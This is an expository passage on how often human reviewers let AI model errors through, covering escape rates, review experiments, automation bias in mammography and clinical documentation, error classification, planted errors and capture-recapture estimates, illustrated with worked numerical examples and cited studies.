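Some evidence also suggests that people and AI miss different cancers. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which an AI and at least one radiologist disagreed. Those the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the radiologists missed. But the study included only cancers with such a disagreement, so the comparison leaves out cancers that the AI and all the radiologists missed.

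An AI can be a useful second reader even when its errors overlap heavily with a person's. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second radiologist with their AI. Together, the first radiologist and the AI found 231 cancers that the two radiologists had missed, but missed 40 that the two radiologists had found. Some of this gain came from the AI's greater accuracy, since it found 54% of all the cancers and the first radiologist found 44%.

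These results are weaker evidence of how well clinicians would check a current language model. The mammography systems are image classifiers that produce a score and mark suspicious areas. A language model that writes a medical report can invent a test result or misquote a patient's history, which these classifiers cannot do, so a radiologist's rate of missed cancers does not show how often a physician would overlook such a mistake.

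The written cases are a closer match, but the five models date from 2023 and 2024, and a much more accurate model would not necessarily have the same κ of 0.29 with physicians. If a model missed only 10% of these cases, its κ with the same physicians could not exceed 0.21. An evaluator would need to run the current model on the same cases and count how many of its errors the physicians share. Seeing the AI's answer may also change what physicians catch. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers caught 85.2% of cancers in their final decisions when an AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist read first.

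## When the person sees the model's answer first

Most people who check a model's work read its answer before forming their own. The share of the model's errors they let through, called the escape rate, can therefore be well above or below the conditional error rate, which is measured when people answer alone.

### Two opposing effects

Seeing the answer can help, because checking is often easier than solving. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. But if a model answers 83 and 101, anyone who multiplies them will get 8,383 and see the mistake. The conditional error rate on this problem would be high and the escape rate close to zero.

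Professional work has similar cases, especially where most of the effort goes into finding evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for courts that decide debt cases in which the defendant has not responded. Case files average about 55 pages. The assistant judges whether the file meets each legal requirement and cites the passages it relied on. In a test with 66 law students, those who had the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The gains were largest where the students had to search a lot of text. These averages include requirements that the assistant judged correctly, so they do not measure how many of its errors the students caught.

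Seeing a plausible wrong answer can also make people more likely to give it. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Pictures explaining the advice did not significantly reduce this effect.

The two effects can be written as one formula. For a given model error, let c be the share of people who would be wrong answering alone. Let s be the share of those people who recognise the error when they see the model's answer, and r the share of the others who accept it although they would have been right alone. Then

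escape rate = c(1 − s) + (1 − c)r.

Suppose s is 50% and r is 20%. If 70% of people would be wrong alone, seeing the model's answer first lowers the escape rate from 70% to 41%. If only 10% would be wrong alone, it raises the rate from 10% to 23%, because the answer can help only that 10% and can mislead the other 90%.

### Comparing blind answers with reviews

To measure the net effect, an evaluator randomly divides people into two groups and gives both the same items. One group answers without seeing the model's output, and the other reviews that output under realistic conditions. For each item the model got wrong, the evaluator compares the share of the first group who answered wrong with the share of the second group who accepted the model's error.

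Suppose a model makes four errors answering questions about a long contract. Forty people answer each question without seeing the model's answers, and another forty review them.

| Model's error | Wrong when answering blind | Let through when reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Lists all the payments with page numbers, but copies one amount wrongly | 28 (70%) | 8 (20%) |
| Misreads an ambiguous clause about liability | 24 (60%) | 28 (70%) |
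| Cites the notice period in the main text, but overlooks a later amendment | 8 (20%) | 24 (60%) |
| Names the wrong company as the buyer | 4 (10%) | 4 (10%) |
| **Average** | **40%** | **40%** |

People working alone often overlook a payment, but reviewers can check the model's list against the pages. For the notice period, people who read the contract themselves usually reach the amendment, while many reviewers find the clause where the model said it was and stop there. Someone with only the blind answers would focus extra checking on the payments, even though three times as many reviewers miss an error in the notice period as in the payments.

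The averages are identical, so comparing only the totals would suggest that seeing the output made no difference. But comparing single items requires many people. The 40-point difference on the notice period has a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 60 points with 40 people in each group, but the interval would be about 1 to 79 points with ten in each.

One group can also answer half the items blind and review the model's answers on the other half, while a second group does the reverse. Nobody then sees an item twice, and differences in ability between the groups matter less. Alternatively, people can answer first, then see the model's output and revise their answers. This design measures s and r directly, but people who have committed to an answer may defend it, so the result may not hold for checkers who read the model's answer first.

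Errors should also be about as rare in the test as they are in the reviewers' normal work. If half the outputs in a test are wrong, reviewers will soon become suspicious of all of them. When errors are rare, the evaluator can spread them over many reviewers so that each sees only a few.

For documents, the comparison also needs the model's unedited drafts. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* used this design with 17 physicians at Kyoto University Hospital. One group wrote discharge summaries and referrals for six simulated patients from scratch, and the other edited a language model's drafts. Comparing the drafts before and after editing can show which errors survived review, and the documents written from scratch show which mistakes physicians make on their own.

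Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, applied a similar design to diagnosis. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, chosen at random, the doctors could see an AI assistant's suggested diagnoses. In the rest, the assistant ran but its suggestions were hidden. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it an estimated 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% of the time if not, so most of the matching errors made by doctors who could see the suggestion would probably have occurred anyway.

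The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. The two conditions also did not contain exactly the same AI errors, because the assistant based its suggestions on the conversation, which depended on what each doctor asked. An evaluator can avoid this problem by generating the model's outputs before the experiment and using the same ones in both conditions. The assistant may have drawn doctors towards its wrong suggestions, but it helped overall. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

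### What readers did when mammography software failed

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. They treated the reader and the software as one system and asked how often the reader would fail when the software did. An earlier trial with 50 readers had found no significant effect of the software on average performance, but only about 16 of its 180 cases were cancers that the software had missed.

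The researchers therefore selected 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong place on 11, and left 9 unmarked. Twenty readers examined the cases with the software's output and missed far more cancers than expected. To find out whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers then asked 19 other readers to examine them without the software.

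| Software's output | Cancers | Missed without the software | Missed with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct place marked | 10 | 10% | 19% |
| Only the wrong place marked | 11 | 34% | 47% |
| No marks | 9 | 54% | 79% |

For the 20 cancers that the software missed, these figures give a conditional error rate of 43% and an escape rate of 61%. Difficulty explains much of the overlap, since readers without the software also missed many of these cancers, but it does not explain why readers with the software missed more.

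After six experienced readers re-examined the films knowing where the cancers were, Alberdi and colleagues classified six of the 30 as probably undetectable. Without those six cancers, readers still missed more of the unmarked cancers when they had the software (67%) than when working alone (46%).

The gap was wider for cancers with no marks (25 points) than for those with marks in the wrong place (13 points). Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have paid less attention to films without marks, or may have noticed something suspicious but taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. Readers were told to examine the films before looking at the software's output, but evidently this did not prevent the effect. Omissions may cause a similar problem in written work. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, points out that they can be especially hard to spot because the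 reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

The readers' experience with the software may have made matters worse. All 20 had used it in the earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of the cancers, but in the new set it missed two thirds. Only ten readers returned a questionnaire about the change, and four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion as before. An escape rate measured with one version of a model may therefore not hold after an update, because reviewers can keep trusting the model as much as before.

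An important weakness of the study is that the researchers added the group without the software afterwards, so they could not assign readers at random. Readers with the software also recalled fewer healthy women for tests and missed more of the cancers that the software had marked correctly. Neither difference was statistically significant, but these readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone.

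In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed the original trial, in which the same 50 readers judged every case with and without the software. They found that the software helped the less able readers but hindered the most able ones on difficult cancers. The average had hidden these opposite effects. One possible reason, based on the formula above, is that able readers working alone would get more of the software's misses right, so the software can turn more of their correct decisions into errors.

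Wrong advice can mislead even experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't measure how much wrong suggestions lowered accuracy relative to no suggestions.

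### Physicians given wrong classifications

Reviewers may also fail to learn from experience that a model is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with the same disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, for both groups. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

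| | Drug works equally for both groups | Drug works for neither group |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

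The physicians followed the labels, which changed the evidence they saw. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the other 30, only because more of them received a drug that worked. The wrong classification could therefore appear correct.

This cannot explain the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug. But a physician who noticed only the patients who recovered after treatment would have counted about 16 "highly sensitive" patients and eight others. To see that the drug was useless, the physicians also had to look at the patients they left untreated.

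Every physician saw the AI's labels, so the experiments have no blind group from which to calculate a conditional error rate. This matters most for the useless drug, which physicians might have overrated without any AI because most patients recovered. The difference between the two groups' ratings is better evidence of the labels' influence, since the groups differed only in the labels they saw.

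The task was also much simpler than medical practice. The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, and the instructions did not say whether anyone had tested the classifier. Vinas and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to real clinical decisions. Still, the results suggest that feedback alone may not teach reviewers that a model is wrong, particularly if they collect less evidence when the model advises against acting.

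### Errors in AI-written discharge summaries

The escape rate can differ greatly between kinds of error in the same document. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department in which clinicians reviewed 58 discharge documents drafted by a language model. They removed 18 of 22 statements that the patient's record did not support, but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. The escape rates were 18% for the unsupported statements (95% interval about 7% to 39%) and 73% for the abbreviations (about 52% to 87%).

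The trial also had 59 documents that clinicians wrote from ordinary templates, but these were for different patients, so they don't provide blind answers to the same items. Blind answers would be of little use for unsupported statements anyway, because a doctor writing a summary from scratch would almost never invent the same detail as the model. The conditional error rate would be close to zero, even though the reviewers missed four of the 22 statements.

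An evaluator could ask doctors to expand the abbreviations in context without seeing the model's answer. If most did so correctly, the high escape rate would come from reading too quickly rather than from ignorance, and teaching doctors the abbreviations would not help much. The trial does not show which explanation is right. The assessors judged none of the discrepancies in the final medical records to be serious, so the missed errors may have been mostly minor.

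Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but as Yesil points out, the number of edits does not measure how many errors remain. At NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, residents edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries, but senior physicians then found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

### Counting false alarms

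A reviewer who rejects every answer has an escape rate of zero, so an evaluator also needs the false alarm rate, the share of the model's correct answers that the reviewer flags as wrong. Flagging 30% of items at random would catch 30% of the errors on average, so a reviewer adds information only if they flag a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones.

Suppose three people review 1,000 answers from a model that is wrong on 100 of them. For the last column, we assume that the reviewer's answer replaces the model's, and that reviewers correct every wrong answer they flag but replace every correct answer they flag with a wrong one.

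| Reviewer | Escape rate | False alarm rate | Items flagged | Flags that are real errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 40% | 5% | 105 | 57% | 85 |
| Suspicious | 20% | 25% | 305 | 26% | 245 |
| Flags everything | 0% | 100% | 1,000 | 10% | 900 |

The suspicious reviewer catches more errors than the selective one, but the final answers contain more than twice as many errors as they would if nobody had checked. If flagged answers went to a third party instead, false alarms would take up time but wouldn't necessarily make correct answers wrong, and missing fewer errors might be worth that time.

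When the reviewer's answer is final, checking reduces the number of errors only if

model's error rate × share of errors repaired > model's accuracy × share of correct answers spoiled.

If a model is wrong on 10% of items, a reviewer who repairs 60% of its errors can spoil up to 6.7% of its correct answers before the final answers become less accurate than the model's own. If the model is wrong on only 2%, the limit is 1.2%. The more accurate the model, the more damage false alarms can do relative to the errors left to repair.

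Reviewers sometimes make good output worse. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, describes a South Korean study in which physicians' edited versions of AI-written emergency notes scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.34 for the unedited drafts. The physicians may have cut some details deliberately to shorten the notes, so not every omission was necessarily a mistake.

Missed errors and false alarms can also move in opposite directions. In the mammography study, readers with the software missed more of the unmarked cancers, but they recalled only 6% of the healthy women whose films had no marks, compared with 12% without the software. Seeing no marks apparently reassured the readers in both cases.

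*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends measuring responses to correct and incorrect AI outputs separately. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, seeing a model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items the model got right. On items it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Blind answers may overstate false alarms, because people often recognise a correct answer they would not have found themselves.

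### When blind answers are enough

If the real checker answers before seeing the model's output and cannot revise afterward, blind answers measure the check directly, so a review experiment is unnecessary.

When the checker sees the model's output, answers given without seeing it are a reasonable substitute for the checker's judgments only if seeing the output changes little. This is most plausible when the output is short, gives no evidence that would make checking easier, and leaves the checker to redo the whole task. A small review experiment can test this by comparing how often people make mistakes with and without the output. The two rates should be close for each important kind of error, since equal averages can hide large differences.

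Blind answers can also set a lower limit on the escape rate. If seeing the output does not help people recognise an error, s is zero and the escape rate is at least as high as the conditional error rate. People are therefore likely to miss errors that most of them would make alone and that the output does not help them spot. A low conditional error rate does not guarantee a low escape rate, because people who know how to get the item right may not use that knowledge when a plausible answer is already in front of them.

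A review experiment is needed when the output is a long draft, may omit or invent things, or includes citations that could expose or disguise an error. It is also needed when choosing how to present the output. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people used AI help to identify which legal provision applied to illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a conventional explanation still chose the right provision in 46% of trials. The figure was 74% with an "evaluative" display, an approach that generally presents evidence for and against the options instead of a single recommendation. People answering blind see neither display, so their conditional error rate could not have predicted the difference.

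## Finding the kinds of error that checkers are least likely to catch

An average escape rate, the share of a model's errors that reviewers let through, can hide a type of error that reviewers nearly always miss. An evaluator can look for such types in five steps:

1. Collect errors that the model made in real work, and confirm that each one is an error.
2. Sort them into types by rules written beforehand.
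3. Measure the escape rate for each type.
4. Rank the types by frequency × escape rate × harm.
5. Confirm the ranking on fresh items.

### A worked example

Suppose a model summarises contracts, and lawyers check each summary before it goes to a client. Auditors have confirmed 100 errors in the model's drafts and sorted them into four types. The lawyers let 33 of the 100 through.

| Type of error | Model's errors | Let through | Escape rate (95% interval) | Share of errors after review |
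|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount or date | 60 | 9 | 15% (8% to 26%) | 27% |
| Missing exception | 25 | 15 | 60% (41% to 77%) | 45% |
| Cited clause does not support the statement | 10 | 8 | 80% (49% to 94%) | 24% |
| Wrong party named | 5 | 1 | 20% (4% to 62%) | 3% |

Wrong amounts and dates are the model's most common error, but the lawyers catch most of them. Missing exceptions make up 25% of the errors before review and 45% afterwards, so they are the most common error in the summaries that clients receive. Unsupported citations have the highest escape rate, at 80%, but there are only ten of them, so their true escape rate could be as low as 49%, which is lower than the rate for missing exceptions.

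Multiplying frequency by escape rate gives the number of errors of each type that get through. The evaluator then multiplies that number by the harm that one escaped error does, here an invented average cost:

| Type of error | Escaped errors | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount or date | 9 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| Missing exception | 15 | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| Unsupported citation | 8 | $5,000 | $40,000 |
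| Wrong party named | 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Unsupported citations now come first, but only if each one costs more than $3,750. Below that, missing exceptions cost more in total. Estimates of harm are often little better than guesses, so it makes sense to check whether other plausible costs change the order.

When nobody can estimate an error's cost in money, people usually grade its severity, and they need written rules to do so consistently. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied errors in AI-written clinical notes. When two AI models graded the importance of the same details without a rubric, their agreement (κ) was only 0.18. With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a different set of details, so the rubric may not explain the whole gain. A clinician from outside the study later used the rubric to grade 12 findings.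 Nine grades matched the existing ones, and the other three were one grade away.

### Collecting the errors

The best way to find the kinds of error that reviewers tend to miss is to have auditors examine a random sample of the model's outputs with more time or better evidence than the reviewers had. The auditors have to check outputs that the reviewers passed as well as those they flagged.

Many organisations have only a log of the errors that reviewers noticed, which makes the kinds of error that reviewers often miss look rarer than they are. In the worked example, the log would contain 51 wrong amounts or dates, 10 missing exceptions, 4 wrong parties and 2 unsupported citations. Unsupported citations would look like the rarest problem, at 3% of the log, although they make up 24% of the errors that reach clients.

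Under the protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, physicians will record the errors they detect in AI-written discharge documents, using seven categories fixed in advance. These records can show which errors physicians catch and how often, but not which ones they overlook. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) point out a related problem with collections of programming errors. Bugs that one person has already caught in a model's code are typically easier for other people to spot too.

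Automated checkers can also miss certain kinds of error. *SecDrift* (2026) used a scanner to look for security flaws in AI-generated code, and the scanner found none in six categories. Two people then examined 90 programs from those categories. In two of the categories, weak cryptography and a flaw that lets attackers insert code into web pages, the zeros reflected the scanner's blind spots more than the safety of the code.

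A collection of only the errors that checkers missed has the opposite bias. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, where three to five experts reviewed each paper. Fabricated citations can therefore get past several reviewers, but we can't tell from this collection how often they do, because it leaves out any that reviewers caught before publication.

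Auditors also have to confirm that each suspected error is real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) searched the computing education literature for fabricated references, and most of the suspicious ones were harmless variants, mismatched records or ordinary citation mistakes. Manual checking left 30 fabricated references in 14 papers. Without that step, the researchers would have counted many real references as fabrications that reviewers had missed.

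The rules for what counts as an error need to be set before collection starts. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Even with the same reviewers, the escape rate could differ greatly depending on which list of errors it was calculated from.

### Sorting errors into types

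An error type is most useful if one kind of check could catch most of the errors in it. For example, comparing two numbers would catch "the amount differs from the one in the contract", but there is no obvious check for "poor reasoning". The definition also must not depend on whether reviewers caught the error. If labellers can create a type called "subtle errors" after seeing the reviewers' results, it will have a high escape rate because of how it was defined. Labellers should therefore work without knowing what the reviewers did.

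#### How far people agree on types

People agree much less about the type of an error than about whether an answer is wrong. In *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), native speakers judged AI models' answers to riddles from dozens of cultures. Two people separately judged 4,246 of the answers. Their agreement (κ) was 0.80 on whether an answer was correct, but only 0.31 on which of 13 types it was, or 0.41 with partial credit for similar types. Most of the 13 types describe errors, but a few describe acceptable answers.

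Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous instructions. If a riddle asks for a particular athlete and the model names another, one person might label the answer as invented and another as the wrong member of the right category. Nguyen and colleagues therefore used the types only to describe the errors, which is sensible at this level of agreement.

Raw agreement can make labels look more reliable than they are. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people agreed 86.8% of the time when applying 17 error codes to 42 records of AI agents at work, and that an AI model assigning the same codes agreed with the people 88.0% of the time. But several codes can apply to one record, and most codes may apply to only a few records. Two people who assigned each code at random to 7% of the records would agree on about 87% of the yes/no decisions. An evaluator should instead report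 κ, which corrects for chance agreement, for each type of error.

#### What mislabelling does to the ranking

Mislabelling tends to make escape rates look more alike, and it can badly distort the rates for rare types. Suppose labellers mistakenly put 6 of the 60 wrong amounts under unsupported citations. About one of those six would have escaped, so the citation type would appear to contain 16 errors, of which about nine escaped. Its measured escape rate would fall from 80% to 56%, below the rate for missing exceptions, even though the labellers misplaced only a tenth of the wrong amounts.

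Clearer definitions can help. Van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, compared how experts and language models applied a 21-item checklist to published studies. The experts and models disagreed most on ambiguous items and conditional items. The researchers replaced vague terms with observable ones, split questions that asked two things at once and removed "if so" follow-ups. Agreement rose, even after correction for chance. The study compared people with models, but the same faults can cause two people to disagree.

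For the contract summaries, "Does the summary omit or misstate an important condition?" has two of these faults. It covers two different errors, and each labeller has to decide which conditions are important. "Does the contract contain an exception to this statement that the summary leaves out?" is easier to answer consistently.

The rules also need to cover errors that fit two types. In the AIM-HEALTH categories, a dose that appears nowhere in the patient's record could be a factual error or a hallucination. A simple rule, such as "use hallucination whenever the source gives no value at all", resolves this ambiguity in advance.

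Two people should then label the same errors separately. If they often confuse two types that the same check would catch, the evaluator can merge them. If the types need different checks, the evaluator should instead rewrite the definitions and have the errors labeled again. If some disagreement remains, the evaluator can calculate the escape rates once with each person's labels to see whether the disagreement affects the ranking.

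### Measuring the escape rate of each type

Reviewers should see the errors under realistic conditions, as in the review experiments described earlier. Measuring which errors they catch is more reliable than relying on intuition. For example, Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, though one might expect omissions to be missed more often.

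A study that tests reviewers on only a few errors cannot show which kinds they miss most, however many reviewers it includes. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors, and at least 13 physicians missed each one. This is good evidence that physicians overlook errors in such drafts, but four drafts are too few to show which types they overlook most.

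Even a study with more errors can have few of each type. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* tested readers on 100 reports containing 64 errors. Two residents caught 39% and 28% of the errors that confused left and right, with 95% intervals of 18% to 64% and 11% to 54%. Both residents probably missed a large share of these errors, but the intervals are too wide to tell whether it was half or four fifths.

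#### Pooling small counts

Merging error types gives larger counts but can hide a type that checkers often miss. In the worked example, combining unsupported citations with wrong parties gives 9 escapes out of 15, or 60%, while the separate rates are 80% and 20%.

A better approach is partial pooling, which moves each type's rate towards the overall rate and moves it furthest when the type has few errors:

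adjusted escape rate = (escaped errors + k × overall escape rate)/(errors + k).

k sets how much weight the overall rate gets. With k = 5, it counts as much as five extra errors. The overall rate in the example is 33%, so the rate for unsupported citations falls from 80% to (8 + 1.65)/15 = 64%. The rate for missing exceptions falls only from 60% to 56%, and the rate for wrong amounts rises from 15% to 16%.

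A statistical model can estimate k from the data. If the types differ more than chance would explain, k will be small and pooling will change the rates little. Partial pooling makes large estimation errors less likely on average, but it can understate the danger of a rare type of error that checkers usually miss. For errors that could do serious harm, the evaluator should also plan for the upper end of the unpooled interval.

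#### The worst of many types

The more types of error an evaluator compares, the more likely it is that one will look bad by chance. Suppose an evaluator sorts 200 errors into 20 types of ten, and every type has a true escape rate of one third. There is about an 80% chance that at least one type will show an escape rate of 60% or more, and about a 33% chance that at least one will reach 70%. The evaluator could spend months fixing a problem that is no worse than the others.

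The escape rate measured for the worst type is usually too high, because the same errors were used to choose the type and to measure its rate. To correct for this, the evaluator collects outputs on new items, applies the same rules and measures the escape rates again, concentrating on the two or three types with the highest rates. Using new reviewers as well shows whether the high rates were specific to the first group.

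If checkers missed 48 of 60 new unsupported citations, the interval would narrow to between 68% and 88%. But if one summary in ten contains an error and one error in ten is an unsupported citation, auditors would have to examine about 6,000 summaries to find 60.

### Planted errors

An evaluator can get as many examples of each type of error as the study needs by planting them, which means editing correct outputs to contain a known mistake. The evaluator then knows where each error is and what type it is. Planted errors are good for comparing reviewers, instructions or ways of presenting an output. They cannot show how often the model makes each type of error, so the frequencies in the ranking still have to come from real work.

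Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, planted 12 errors in an AI-written report of about 1,200 words: four fabricated or misattributed citations, four logical fallacies, and four conclusions that did not match the evidence. The 639 students who took the test caught 54% of the errors on average. Students received credit for an error only if they explained what was wrong, and the researchers also counted correct passages that students marked as errors.

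The 54% partly reflects how Fan and Chang built the test. After a pilot, they planned to rewrite the items in any error type that more than 90% or fewer than 10% of people caught. This makes sense for a test that compares groups of students, because an item that everyone catches or everyone misses doesn't separate the groups. But an evaluator looking for dangerous errors should keep the items that almost nobody catches. Fan and Chang also warn that four errors of each type are too few for firm conclusions about the types.

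#### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Artificial errors may be easier to spot because they don't fit the surrounding text. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into published AI papers. People who examined 50 of these contradictions judged that 34% did not follow coherently from the neighbouring sentences. A reviewer could notice the poor fit without understanding the error.

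Planted errors can also look natural without being representative of real ones, so it isn't enough to show that people can't tell them apart. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of AI-generated programs containing errors for students' work. But over two thirds of the artificial programs had either a wrong condition or a mistake at a boundary, such as stopping a loop one step early. Students' real errors were more varied, and 28% did not fit any of the main categories.

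Planted errors can also be too hard. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and asked them to check that an AI critic sometimes missed each bug. People found these bugs harder to catch than the natural ones in the study, and they were also more severe on average. But a person had already caught all the natural bugs, so we can learn little from the comparison about natural bugs that nobody had noticed.

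How obvious an error is can matter as much as its type. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of graded severity in scientific papers and found that AI reviewers generally caught more of them as they became more blatant. If an evaluator plants blatant omissions and subtle wrong amounts, the omissions may escape less often only because they are more obvious. Planted errors should therefore have about the same range of severity as real errors of the same type.

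A checker's results on planted errors can differ from its results on real work. Fox and colleagues tested automated checkers on complete clinical notes and on notes from which they had removed a single fact. One checker flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. On real notes, using the same rule, it flagged 51.7% of those with confirmed omissions and 22.4% of those in which the researchers had found no error. The real notes were generally less complete, so the checker had more to flag. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been omissions that nobody had confirmed.

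A good way to make planted errors more realistic is to copy real ones. If the model once cited a clause on late payment to support a statement about termination, the evaluator can make the same substitution in other summaries. The evaluator can then test the planted errors against the few real ones. If reviewers miss eight of ten real citation errors but only 30% of the planted ones, the planted ones are too easy to catch, and the evaluator should not use their escape rate.

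### Estimating remaining errors from two reviewers' overlap

Some organisations try to estimate how many errors remain without auditing the outputs that passed. They compare the errors two reviewers found, using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count wild animals. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) describes how software teams use it to decide whether to keep inspecting a document. If the inspectors mostly find the same defects, the team infers that few remain.

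Suppose two reviewers separately check the same summaries. Each finds 60 errors, and 48 of these are the same. The second reviewer therefore found 80% of the first reviewer's errors (48 of 60). If the two work independently, the second reviewer should also have found about 80% of all the errors, so there should be 60/0.80 = 75 in total. The general formula is

estimated total = first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds/finds in common.

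Together they found 60 + 60 − 48 = 72 different errors, so the estimate implies that only 3 are left.

But if there were really 100 errors, 28 would be left, more than nine times as many as estimated. This can easily happen if the reviewers share a blind spot. Say each reviewer has an 80% chance of noticing each of 75 errors and no chance of noticing the other 25. Each reviewer finds 60, with 48 in common, just as before. The estimate of 75 is correct for the errors the reviewers can find, but it leaves out the other 25, which appear on neither list.

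*On the estimation of population size* (2017) describes the same failure in public health and demography, where people missing from one list are often missing from the other. The two reviewers' mistakes are correlated in the same way. Across all 100 errors, the κ between their hits and misses is 0.5. Nobody can calculate that κ from the two lists alone, because it also depends on the 28 errors that neither reviewer found.

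Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all miss the same kinds of error. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* says a suitable estimate needs at least four inspectors. In the example, four reviewers would find nearly all of the 75 noticeable errors, but the estimate would still be about 75, and the team would be even more confident that almost nothing was left.

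The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers specialise in different errors. If each found 60 of the 100 errors but only 30 were found by both, the formula would give a total of 120. Such an overestimate may be more likely when a person and an AI review the same work. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared human and AI review comments on files that instruct AI coding agents. Formatting accounted for 19.0% of the AI comments and 2.8% of the human ones, while missing content accounted for 5.4% of the AI comments and 24.6% of the human ones.

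Applying a stronger check to a random sample of the outputs that both reviewers passed is safer than relying on the capture-recapture estimate. Suppose the reviewers had seen 1,000 summaries, each with at most one error. Both reviewers would have passed 928 of them, including 28 with an error. A random sample of 300 from those 928 would include about nine summaries with an error, whereas the capture-recapture estimate would predict one.

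### Choosing a different check

Even when an evaluator knows which errors usually escape, a second review may achieve little if it works in the same way as the first. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, two AI judges from different companies shared about two thirds of their errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that having an AI review the same work again in the same session seemed to change which types of error it caught without catching more overall, but the paper did not test this directly.

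A check of a different kind relies on evidence or knowledge that the first reviewers did not use. For the contract summaries, it could be one of these:

| Type of error | Different check | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount or date | Software recalculates totals and compares every number with the contract | A correct number attached to the wrong payment |
| Missing exception | Someone lists the contract's exceptions, then looks for each one in the summary | An exception missing from the list |
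| Unsupported citation | Someone opens every cited clause and compares it with the statement | A clause that is easy to misread |

Looking up sources is a good way to catch fabricated references, since readers rarely notice that a plausible reference doesn't exist. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* recommends checking that the work exists, that its authors, title and venue match, and that its identifier leads to the right paper. A person would then look at anything that still seemed suspicious. But a title search would not reveal that the model had misreported a real paper's findings, so someone has to read the paper to catch that error.

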